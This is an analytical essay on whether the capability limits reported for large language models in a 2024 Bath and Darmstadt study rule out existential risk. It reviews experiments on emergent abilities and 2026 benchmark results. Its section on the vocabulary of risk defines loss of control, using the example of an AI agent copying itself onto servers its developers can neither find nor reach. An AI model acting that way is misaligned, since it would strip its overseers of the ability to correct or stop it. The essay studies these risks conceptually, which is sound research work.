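# Do the capability limits of language models remove existential-risk concerns, and which misuse risks remain?

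## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

In August 2024 the University of Bath announced that ChatGPT and other large language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large text collections to predict the next piece of text. The announcement accompanied a conference paper, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024), by five researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. After more than 1,000 experiments, the researchers concluded that LLMs do not develop reasoning abilities of their own as they grow. Iryna Gurevych in Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi in Bath led the study. Given the results, Gurevych wanted future research to focus on other risks, such as fake news, and Tayyar Madabushi thought it premature to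 regulate on the basis of "perceived existential threats".

The worry they were answering grew out of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and asked whether further scaling (bigger models, more data, more computation) would bring more such surprises. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to step back from "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Two months later hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement, hosted by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear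 war. The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park later that year. In a post on Bath's policy blog, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi counts the summit among the actions this fear helped bring about.

### Models and how people use them

A base model is an LLM trained only to predict text. When given a multiple-choice question, it may continue the question instead of answering it. In their first trials, Lu and colleagues saw such models add more answer choices, and sometimes whole new questions.

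Base models become far more useful through in-context learning, which means doing a task by following examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, illustrate it with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Ordinary addition would give 11, but the 70-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA 3 answers 12, which fits the rule behind the two examples, a + b + 1. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a study of the same task, known as off-by-one addition, reports that accuracy always rose with the number of examples in the prompt.

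Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and good answers, so that the model responds to requests. In one pair, the instruction might be to say whether "Lina met two nurses" entails that Lina met at least one woman, and the answer would be no. After enough of this training, the model can handle requests that contain no worked examples, the kind most people give ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model still uses the mechanism behind in-context learning, with the instruction taking the place of the examples. They call this implicit in-context learning, and much of their argument depends on it.

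Developers build an agent by connecting an LLM to tools and running it in a loop, so it can take many steps toward a goal without a new prompt for each one. For example, a coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again. Lu and colleagues did not test any agents.

### What counts as emergent

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Three-digit addition is the usual example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and performance jumped at 13 billion. A second example is more relevant to predictions about what scaling cannot do. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings in context even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective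 was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the same test at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had suggested.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says a dangerous ability that arrives suddenly may leave no time for precautions. Its example is a model that becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities at a certain size. Lu and colleagues would call that a latent hazardous ability, their term for a dangerous ability, such as planning, that might appear unpredictably as models grow.

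Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is itself emergent. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) count it as emergent in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Wei and colleagues include abilities that appear only when the prompt contains examples, and they also include instruction following. Lu and colleagues exclude both, because smaller models already show them to a lesser degree and their growth is therefore predictable. So when a large model solves a new kind of problem from a few examples, Wei and colleagues may record a new ability where Lu and colleagues see a stronger version of an old technique. The model solves the problem either way, so Lu and colleagues' claim of "no emergent abilities" does not mean that larger models can do nothing new.

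"Complex reasoning" in the public statements refers to functional linguistic abilities, which concern the use of language in the world. Lu and colleagues distinguish these from formal linguistic abilities, which concern the rules of language, and hold that only functional abilities could be hazardous. Working out which of three books is leftmost on a shelf from two statements about their order is a functional ability, while identifying "bolheavened" as the verb in "The grilshaws bolheavened whincely" is a formal one.

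Bonial and colleagues later set a stricter standard. They borrow an ordered scale from educational psychology that begins with remembering, understanding and applying, and they argue that LLMs get no further than understanding. A pupil who can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar ones has reached understanding, but applying takes the kind of skill a linguist uses to work out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language.

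### The vocabulary of risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore be existential even if everyone lived. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be if humanity recovered.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that had copied itself onto servers its developers could neither find nor reach would probably qualify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions in the literature and finds no common one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*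 (2026) uses a broader definition, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Loss of control is not the same as extinction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even irrecoverable cases would vary in severity.

Misuse means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write personalised phishing emails. The term doesn't cover accidental harm, such as when a chatbot tells a nurse the wrong dose.

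A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system's abilities and situation could lead to a particular harm. In phishing, for example, the model writes convincing messages, a criminal sends them, and some recipients hand over their passwords. Threat models that end in extinction tend to have more steps, and it helps to know which step an argument is meant to rule out.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from its capability, which is what it can do. A chatbot that can write a phishing email but refuses to has the capability without the propensity. Bengio and colleagues treat capability and propensity as separate conditions for loss of control, and add a third, a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.

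Controllability is how well the people responsible for a system can direct, limit, correct and stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Controllability also depends on how the model is released. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

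### The argument in steps

Put together from the paper and its authors' public statements, the argument has four premises and two conclusions.

- (P1) LLMs show no reasoning beyond what prompts, memory and language skill supply.
- (P2) Scaling will not change this.
- (P3) An existential threat from LLMs would have to come from hazardous abilities that emerge unpredictably.
- (P4) Without such abilities, models do only what users direct.
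- (C1) So LLMs pose no existential threat.
- (C2) So research and regulation should turn to misuse.

P1 is the premise the experiments address, and Lu and colleagues are firmer about it for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. They report no emergent functional ability in the largest base model they tested, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, once they rule out in-context learning. For instruction-tuned models, the ones most people use, they propose implicit in-context learning as the "more likely" explanation and leave its exact mechanism to future work.

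P2 goes beyond what the paper's experiments measured. The paper says that further scaling "will probably not alter this trend". It also extends its findings to any model, whatever its size, that hallucinates (produces fluent falsehoods) or needs careful prompting, and it names GPT-4, which it did not test. The reasoning seems to be that these two weaknesses are symptoms of a system that follows instructions without understanding the problem, so any model with the symptoms has the same limits. That is a fairly bold inference. The University of Bath put P2 more strongly, calling larger models "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

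P3, by contrast, concerns where danger comes from, so no test of logical deduction or arithmetic could establish it. Lu and colleagues take up others' concern that unpredictable reasoning and planning abilities might be hazardous, and they trace the safety issues with LLMs to abilities that appear without explicit training. But the argument requires every existential threat from LLMs to arise from such abilities, not just that such abilities would be dangerous. P3 therefore has to exclude existential threats from hazardous abilities that developers trained on purpose or that improved gradually and visibly, since neither kind would be emergent on anyone's definition.

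The support for P4 comes mostly from Tayyar Madabushi. He argues in the blog that following examples implies a lack of autonomy because completing a task from examples requires explicit and clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks. If LLMs work that way, the user supplies the direction and the model carries it out. In the Bath announcement, he therefore rejects the fear that a model "will go away and do something completely unexpected". Rejecting that fear involves a claim about propensity as well as ability, since a system that needs detailed instructions to do a task well might still do things nobody asked for, and do them badly.

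If P1, P2 and P3 are all true, C1 follows. P4 adds the separate claim that people can control LLMs. C2 needs another premise, because one could accept that LLMs pose no existential threat and still ask whether misuse deserves more attention than it gets, or whether the existential debate has taken any attention from it. Tayyar Madabushi supplies that premise when he objects that the threat narrative "diverts attention from the genuine issues".

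### Three wordings of the conclusion

C1 is stated more strongly in some places than in others. In the paper, Lu and colleagues say they "do not contend that future AI systems could never pose an existential threat". They argue that the evidence from LLM abilities does not support the concern, and they write in a closing ethics statement that their findings do not remove the need for "ongoing vigilance in AI safety research". They are less cautious when listing their contributions, where they write of "affirming" the safety of LLMs and "dispelling concerns" about latent hazardous abilities. Still, someone who reads the whole paper will take the claim to be about missing evidence, and open to revision if the evidence changes.

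The University of Bath's press release turns this into a claim about what LLMs are. The university wrote that they "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe", and that developers can go on deploying them "without safety concerns", though people can still misuse them. The release omits the qualification about future AI systems and the call for vigilance. Later in the release, Gurevych is more measured, commenting that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". TU Darmstadt (2024) published the same comment under a headline that was also more cautious, "Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all".

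The claim seems to have shifted from denying that emergent abilities are inherently uncontrollable to calling them inherently controllable. In the blog, Tayyar Madabushi challenges the idea that these abilities are "inherently uncontrollable or unpredictable", and Lu and colleagues use nearly the same phrase on a web page that summarises the paper. That wording allows that the abilities may still be hard to control in some settings, whereas calling them inherently controllable does not.

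The blog's position on future risk falls somewhere between those of the other two texts. Tayyar Madabushi allows that "a completely different technology" might one day present an existential risk, but adds that nothing at present indicates that this is likely or even possible. The paper's phrase "future AI systems" could include systems built around an LLM, whereas "a completely different technology" suggests that any such danger would come from something other than LLMs.

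He has since drawn the boundary differently. Bonial and colleagues, a group that includes him, limit their account of what LLMs can do to text-only models. They expressly exclude agents, models with tools and hybrid systems because feedback and explicit computation "can materially alter model capability". As now stated, the claim doesn't cover an agent with an LLM inside it, though such an agent is hardly a completely different technology.

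## What did the experiments behind the claim find?

Lu and colleagues tested P1 by removing worked examples from the prompt and by removing instruction tuning, since either might account for a model's apparent reasoning. Both techniques become effective at roughly the model size at which researchers had reported emergent abilities. So a large model that solves a logic puzzle after seeing five solved ones may have become better at logic, or only better at picking up a pattern from examples. As far as Lu and colleagues knew, no earlier study measuring emergent abilities had separated these explanations.

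A base model given no examples has neither aid. If such a model suddenly became able to do logical deduction at a certain size, in-context learning could not be the reason, so this was the critical test. On a web page about the paper, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues liken giving a model examples in a prompt to training it on a task. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another may do this very well, but that wouldn't show that it had developed general reasoning, because it had practised that task.

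### Twenty models and twenty-two tasks

The 20 models came from four families (GPT, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and ranged from 60 million to 175 billion parameters. The most important was davinci, the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3. The researchers also tested text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version that Lu and colleagues describe as the model behind ChatGPT without the ability to chat. They tested the GPT and T5 models on all 22 tasks but the seven LLaMA and Falcon models on only four, so there is little evidence that the results hold for those two families.

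Earlier studies had called 17 tasks in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, emergent in GPT-3. Lu and colleagues used all but three, which required free-form answers that are hard to score automatically. For comparison, they added seven other BIG-bench tasks, chosen at random, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They ran the tasks with no examples in the prompt and again with five.

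The researchers turned each question into a sentence for the model to finish, so that base models wouldn't just add more answer choices. One prompt describes a family's anniversary dinner at a new restaurant, lists three things the family might do next, and ends "but the correct answer is". A base model may still answer in its own words, so the researchers used BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, to find the option closest to the model's answer. For three tasks whose answers were numbers or codes, they required an exact match.

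The researchers also tested instruction-tuned models with examples, as earlier studies had done, and the emergent abilities reappeared. The set-up could detect emergence where others had found it, so its absence in the other tests is more informative.

### What GPT-3 could do without examples

The table groups the 22 tasks by how davinci performed on them with no examples in the prompt.

| Result for davinci | Number | Tasks |
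|---|---:|---|
| No better than guessing | 9 | Causal judgement, English proverbs, rhyming, tracking shuffled objects, GSM8K, codenames, figure-of-speech detection, logical deduction, modified arithmetic |
| Better than guessing, and predictable from smaller models | 9 | Implicatures, Commonsense QA, analytic entailment, common morpheme, fact checker, phrase relatedness, physical intuition, Social IQA, strange stories |
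| Less than five points better than guessing, and unpredictable | 2 | Misconceptions, Strategy QA |
| Clearly better than guessing, and unpredictable | 2 | Nonsense-word grammar, Hindu knowledge |

Only the last two tasks, nonsense-word grammar and Hindu knowledge, are clearly emergent, and Lu and colleagues consider neither a sign of reasoning. Nonsense-word grammar is a formal ability, and a model can often manage it by spotting familiar endings, such as the "-ed" in "bolheavened". A model can use memory to answer the Hindu knowledge questions, such as which deity Hindus associate with creation. Nonsense-word grammar wasn't on the earlier lists of emergent abilities. Of the 14 tasks that were, only Hindu knowledge is still clearly emergent.

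The two marginal cases are yes-or-no and true-or-false tasks, where guessing gets about half the answers right. Strategy QA is the more interesting one because its questions require reasoning steps that they don't state. To answer whether frost is common during some college commencements, for example, the model has to connect the ceremonies with the time of year and the weather. Lu and colleagues judged that a model could answer 27 of 50 sampled questions from memory alone. The gain over guessing was so small that the task is weak evidence either way.

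The nine predictable tasks matter more for P1. In one of them, Social IQA, a model reads about a social situation and chooses a sensible next step or motive. Lu and colleagues class this as a functional ability and found that memory alone could answer none of the questions they sampled. GPT-3 still did better than chance without being given examples. The ability doesn't count as emergent because GPT-3's performance was predictable from smaller models' results.

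Commonsense QA is a clearer example of a task that models can partly do even though the results don't class the ability as emergent. One question asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and the right answer is "populated areas". When one of the researchers marked 50 base-model answers by hand, 54% were correct, against 20% for guessing. Lu and colleagues classify this task as functional too, and thought a model could answer only three of 50 questions from memory. They might attribute the success to language skill, since "people" and "populated" are close in meaning. But if language skill can also account for success on functional tasks, formal and functional abilities become harder to distinguish.

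The hand marking was meant to catch correct answers that the automatic scoring had missed, but the scoring had mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. In the implicatures task, the model has to say whether an indirect reply means yes or no. BERTScore credited 58% of the sampled answers, while the human marker accepted only 6%. This helps Lu and colleagues' case, because generous scoring is unlikely to hide an emergent ability. It also raises a doubt about the test. Guessing yes or no at random would be right about half the time, so a score of 6% probably means that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer. The hand-marked score on analytic entailment was also well below chance, at 14% against 48%.

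Lu and colleagues reply that the base models did seem to understand what the tasks required. In causal judgement, for example, they answered yes or no, as they should. On some other tasks, though, the low scores may still reflect trouble with the format as much as with reasoning.

With so few models, it is also hard to judge whether a gain was predictable. The base GPT series had only four sizes, and the two largest had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. When the researchers asked for a letter instead of a written answer, the list of tasks that improved changed somewhat. Physical intuition became the only task with a notable and unpredictable gain, which they attributed to memory. Common morpheme, in which the model works out what a shared word part means, also improved. They describe that task as requiring "reasoning" but discount the gain because the test has only 50 questions. Neither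 format produced a clear case of emergent reasoning, though whether an individual task counts as emergent seems to depend on the format.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Whether an ability looks emergent can also depend on how researchers score it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady progress look sudden.

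Their argument starts with a single token, the word, word fragment or digit that a model produces at each step. Suppose the model's loss per token, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly with N. If a task requires L correct tokens in a row and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is roughly the single-token probability raised to the power L.

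If larger models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50%, then 80%, then 95% of the time, the share of fully correct answers, which is that accuracy raised to the fifth power, rises from about 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Scoring only fully correct answers makes the smallest model look as though it can hardly add, while counting wrong digits shows that the models were improving all along.

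Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps in performance disappeared when they scored the same outputs by edit distance, which counts how many tokens have to change to make the answer right. With more test questions, even the small models scored above zero under the original all-or-nothing metric. In BIG-bench, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had marked as emergent appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grading. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent jump in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

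Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. If the right answer is 9724 and the model writes 2724, edit distance counts only one error, though the answer is off by 7,000. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes the opposite problem with exact matching, which treats an answer off by one digit as no better than one off by a billion. Both complaints seem fair, and the better metric depends on the use. A bank needs the whole number to be right, while a researcher forecasting the next model's performance wants to see partial progress.

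Later studies reviewed by Berti and colleagues had mixed results. Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that jumps on two knowledge tests remained under smoother metrics. Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. Near a critical size, some copies learned the task and others failed, while the chance of success rose gradually with size. A single series of models could therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth climb depending on which copies it included. Sun and Wang looked at thousands of publicly ranked models and found no sharp jumps on any of 12 benchmarks. Sharp transitions seem to occur in some settings, but they are probably less common than the early lists suggested.

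Lu and colleagues also conclude that emergent abilities are not really emergent, but their argument differs from that of Schaeffer and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that the progress is sudden, but they accept that larger models get better at arithmetic. Their arithmetic prompts also include two worked examples, so their results provide little evidence about what models can do without help. Lu and colleagues ask where the ability comes from. They report that their finding also holds under edit distance, so it doesn't depend on one harsh metric.

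Still, the argument from metrics is a reason for caution about the nine tasks on which davinci did no better than guessing. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise for some time before the model begins to choose it. A chance-level score on logical deduction therefore doesn't show that models had made no progress on the task, or that a larger model would also fail.

### Implicit in-context learning

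The base-model results could not by themselves explain ChatGPT, so Lu and colleagues relied on implicit in-context learning, in which an instruction serves the same purpose as examples. They illustrate this with the question "What is 920214*2939?". A large model might complete the pattern as though the question followed a list of solved multiplications. They call this picture "very naive and simplistic" and do not claim that the model writes such a list internally.

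Lu and colleagues compared GPT-J, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, with Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters. They gave GPT-J examples in the prompt so that it could use in-context learning, and gave Flan-T5-large none. Flan-T5-large did no better when they did supply examples, which they took to mean that it was too small for ordinary in-context learning. They reasoned that if instruction tuning created a new kind of ability, the two models should solve rather different sets of tasks.

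The two sets were similar. Of the 21 tasks compared, there were only five where one model did markedly better than guessing and the other did not. GPT-J did better at Hindu knowledge, where its size helps with recall, and at analytic entailment and implicatures. Flan-T5-large did better at logical deduction and codenames, which both involve detailed instructions.

In a second comparison, the researchers tested whether size would change the result. They gave the same tasks, without examples, to Flan-T5-large and to text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, which have more than 200 times as many parameters. On 16 of 22 tasks, either both Flan-T5-large and the larger models beat guessing or neither did. Some of the differences on the other six arose because the larger models were better at recall. Lu and colleagues concluded that greater size and training on program code had made little difference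 to which tasks an instruction-tuned model can solve. This comparison is the main experimental support for P2.

However, their measure was coarse. They counted a task as solvable if a model clearly beat guessing, partly because differences in size and training data make exact scores hard to compare. A model with 40% correct and a model with 95% correct could therefore both count as solving a task. So the second comparison supports a claim about the range of tasks much more than a claim about how well larger models do them.

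Overlap in the tasks two models solve is also weak evidence that they share a mechanism. Two unrelated models that each solved half of 21 tasks would agree on about ten or eleven by chance, so agreement on 16 probably needs an explanation. But the explanation could be that some tasks are harder than others. Two pupils who learned arithmetic by different methods will tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong, and a teacher couldn't tell from their marks which method either had used. Lu and colleagues predict that a reasoning model would solve a substantially different set of tasks, but they don't support that prediction well enough.

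Lu and colleagues chose Flan-T5-large because it seemed too small to learn from examples in its prompt, yet they explain its success by the mechanism behind such in-context learning. They also suggest that converting instructions into examples would be easy for "a very large model", which Flan-T5-large is not. Perhaps instruction tuning had already given the model whatever the examples could add. Their explanation could then still hold, but this would weaken their reason for saying that the model couldn't use in-context learning.

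Lu and colleagues argue that their theory is preferable because it is simpler. It relies only on in-context learning, which researchers already know exists, whereas nobody has definitively shown emergent reasoning. That is a reasonable place to start, though implicit in-context learning is itself an additional assumption.

### Ninety more models

Three of the researchers, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, later ran a better-controlled experiment, reported in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They compared instruction-tuned models with their own base versions. Each pair shared an architecture and initial training, so differences in either could no longer affect the result.

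The researchers tuned 90 models, starting from LLaMA-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The tuning was fairly light, with a single pass through 20,000 training examples drawn from 37 tasks. Some models learned to answer directly. Others learned to write two examples of the task before answering, and the researchers gave those examples to the untuned base model to see whether it could use them.

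The table shows some of the scores for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, in per cent. In SNLI, which was among the tasks used in tuning, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In QNLI, it has to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. QNLI was not in the tuning data, but similar tasks were.

| Task | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Instruction-tuned |
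|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| QNLI | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| SNLI | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |

On the first four tasks, which were unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned model did about as well as the base model given examples. Both solved school maths problems fairly often but failed to keep track of shuffled objects. We would expect this if instruction tuning mainly helped the model use abilities it already had. On SNLI the tuned model was far ahead, and on QNLI it did better than guessing while the base model did not. Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute such gaps to the tasks in the tuning data.

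The researchers also ranked the tasks by score for each version of a model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The base model with examples and the tuned model had significantly correlated rankings, as did the corresponding versions of the other two models. In a smaller set of experiments on sentence-inference tasks, the correlation between the directly tuned model and a base model using generated examples was 0.71. The correlation between the example-writing model's own answers and those of a base model using its examples was 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

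The weaker result doesn't quite fit the theory. If the example-writing model relied on the examples it wrote, one might expect a base model given them to succeed on the same tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues point out that the model's final answer may not depend on the examples before it, and that these experiments covered few tasks.

The researchers also tried to break the main correlation by making the prompts more complex, translating them into Scottish Gaelic, and replacing informative labels such as "Premise" with neutral ones such as "Input 1". Both the base and tuned models performed worse. If tuning had given a model a more general way of solving problems, one might have expected the tuned model to cope better than its base version.

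This is better evidence than the overlap between GPT-J and Flan-T5-large, and it fairly strongly supports the view that light instruction tuning adds little to what a base model can already do when given examples. It doesn't show whether the base model reasons, because a high correlation is just as compatible with both versions reasoning as with neither. Tasks also differ in difficulty and in how researchers score them, so ranking the tasks by score would give somewhat similar orders for almost any two competent models.

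Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and conclude that the initial training data limit what tuned models can do. This conclusion relies on other research into base models and on findings that LLMs struggle when familiar rules change, as in base-9 addition. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how in-context learning works, and they cite work suggesting that it can handle tasks absent from the training data. They also state that models extrapolate from their training data rather than only recalling it. The important question is then how far models can extrapolate, which these experiments do not measure.

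Their summary of the earlier study also overstates its results. They cite it as showing that base models are "not inherently capable" of complex tasks requiring more than memory. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's above-chance scores on Social IQA and Commonsense QA, unless "complex" excludes social situations and everyday common sense.

### Do examples teach an ability or reveal it?

Much of the dispute over P1 is about what counts as an "inherent" ability. Lu and colleagues argue that a test with examples measures only what a model can do when shown what to do. They cite research suggesting that in-context learning resembles training, in that the model in effect adjusts itself to the examples as it reads them. On this view, a model that needs examples to solve a puzzle has shown no more inherent ability than a model trained on such puzzles.

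The GSM8K scores make this hard to accept. LLaMA-2's score rose from 0.7% to 58.2% when Bigoulaeva and colleagues added examples to the prompt. A few solved problems can show a model that it should pick one of the options, but they can hardly teach it to read English, work out which quantities matter and do the sums. Most of that ability must already have been in its parameters. The 0.7% score was also far below chance, which suggests that the base model wasn't treating the task as a multiple-choice test.

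Bigoulaeva and colleagues themselves cite research by Wies and colleagues suggesting that in-context learning may have more to do with identifying a task than learning it. If so, a test without examples partly measures whether a model can identify the intended task. Similarly, a person who can't solve an unfamiliar puzzle until they see one worked example had most of the necessary ability beforehand.

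Lu and colleagues would probably answer that they wanted to know whether the model might plan and reason independently of what its prompt calls for, which is what people fear in a latent hazardous ability, and not whether it could do the task with help. A test without examples makes some sense for that purpose. If GPT-3 can't do logical deduction until somebody demonstrates it, it is less likely to start doing so unasked. Whether this makes a model controllable depends on more than these tests measure.

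The distinction matters much less for misuse, because a person who wants a model to do something harmful can supply the examples, and a developer can supply the instruction tuning. The results could even support the opposite conclusion. If a few examples can raise a model's score from almost zero to more than 50%, users may find further abilities in existing models by writing better prompts, and a safety test with poor prompts may miss those abilities.

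### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Lu and colleagues could not run their critical test on GPT-4 because OpenAI had not released its base version. They expected the same result anyway because GPT-4 also hallucinates and gives contradictory steps when it explains its answers. In their theory, a model hallucinates when the prompt doesn't give it enough to form useful examples, so it falls back on the most statistically likely text. They give the same reason for why prompts need careful wording. They argue that models with emergent reasoning would not hallucinate or need prompt engineering.

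Hallucination is not evidence for implicit in-context learning over real but unreliable reasoning, because either would produce it. People who reason well also misremember facts, answer confidently when they should say they don't know, and misread badly worded questions. A model might reason about a logic puzzle and then invent a legal citation, since recalling a citation takes knowledge more than inference.

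The evidence from contradictory steps is somewhat better. When a model reaches the right answer after writing wrong intermediate steps, its written explanation probably wasn't how it got there. This is a good reason not to trust such explanations, but it doesn't show how the model did reach the answer.

It is also unclear what result from an instruction-tuned model would count against the theory. A large base model could have provided a counterexample by suddenly doing well, without examples, on a functional task that memory can't solve, and Lu and colleagues looked for such a case. Under the theory, however, a tuned model that solves a new task with examples is using in-context learning, and one that solves it without examples is using implicit in-context learning. Failures and hallucinations also count in the theory's favour. So no score by a tuned model could on its own show that it reasons,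 however hard the task.

Comparing a tuned model with its base version comes closer to a real test. If the tuned model solved a task that its base version could not solve with any number of good examples, and the tuning data contained nothing similar, that would be evidence of a new ability. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found no such case among their BIG-bench tasks, though they studied only models of up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers could also look inside a model to see whether it processes an instruction the same way as a set of examples. Either approach requires access to the model's parameters or its base version, and outside researchers had neither for GPT-4.

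## Do the limits found in 2024 hold for the systems of 2026?

P2 is the claim that scaling will not give LLMs the reasoning they lacked in the 2024 experiments. Since those experiments, the leading companies have built larger models, but they have also changed how they train the models and what they connect them to. Whether P2 still holds therefore depends partly on what counts as scaling.

### What developers changed

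The most important change was probably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the steps in its successful attempts more likely. Unlike instruction tuning, this doesn't require example answers to imitate, so a model could in principle find a method that nobody had demonstrated.

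Developers also train models to reason at length in writing before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls these large reasoning models and includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 among them. Such a model can try one approach, find a mistake in it and start again. Tools and agent loops add feedback from outside the model, such as the result of a failed test.

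The 2024 experiments did not test reasoning models or agents. Their most advanced model, text-davinci-003, predates reasoning models, and Lu and colleagues prompted the models to answer immediately, without working through the problem first. Bigoulaeva and colleagues later trained 90 models with instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning.

If P2 is only the claim that more parameters and more text will not produce reasoning, the systems of 2026 can't refute it, because their developers changed several things at once. But that narrow claim doesn't support C1, because concluding that LLMs pose no existential threat requires the limits to persist under whatever training and tools developers add.

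### Unfamiliar games and hard mathematics

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, runs ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that comes closest to testing what P1 rules out. The ARC Prize *Leaderboard* page describes two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as measures of "passive fluid intelligence". Their puzzles come with a few solved examples, so Lu and colleagues could attribute any success to in-context learning. ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in an unfamiliar turn-based game without examples or instructions, and the model has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

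Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose quickly in 2026. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two results come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the game and determine what carries over from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. The table shows Astra's scores at four settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons.

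| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The Standard score is the fair one for comparing companies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter, and that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. The higher score seems more relevant to what the model can do, though. ARC Prize describes the harnesses as differing in what the model can remember, not in the information it gets about the games, and a person playing the same games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

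A low score can reflect the test's set-up as much as the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With two settings enabled, retained reasoning and compression, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own later tests of Astra. The low scores of some base models in 2024 probably also reflected the set-up as much as the models.

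Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. This looks much like working out a general rule and using it, which is what Bonial and colleagues mean by "applying". However, the games are closed and deterministic, and ARC Prize has said that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

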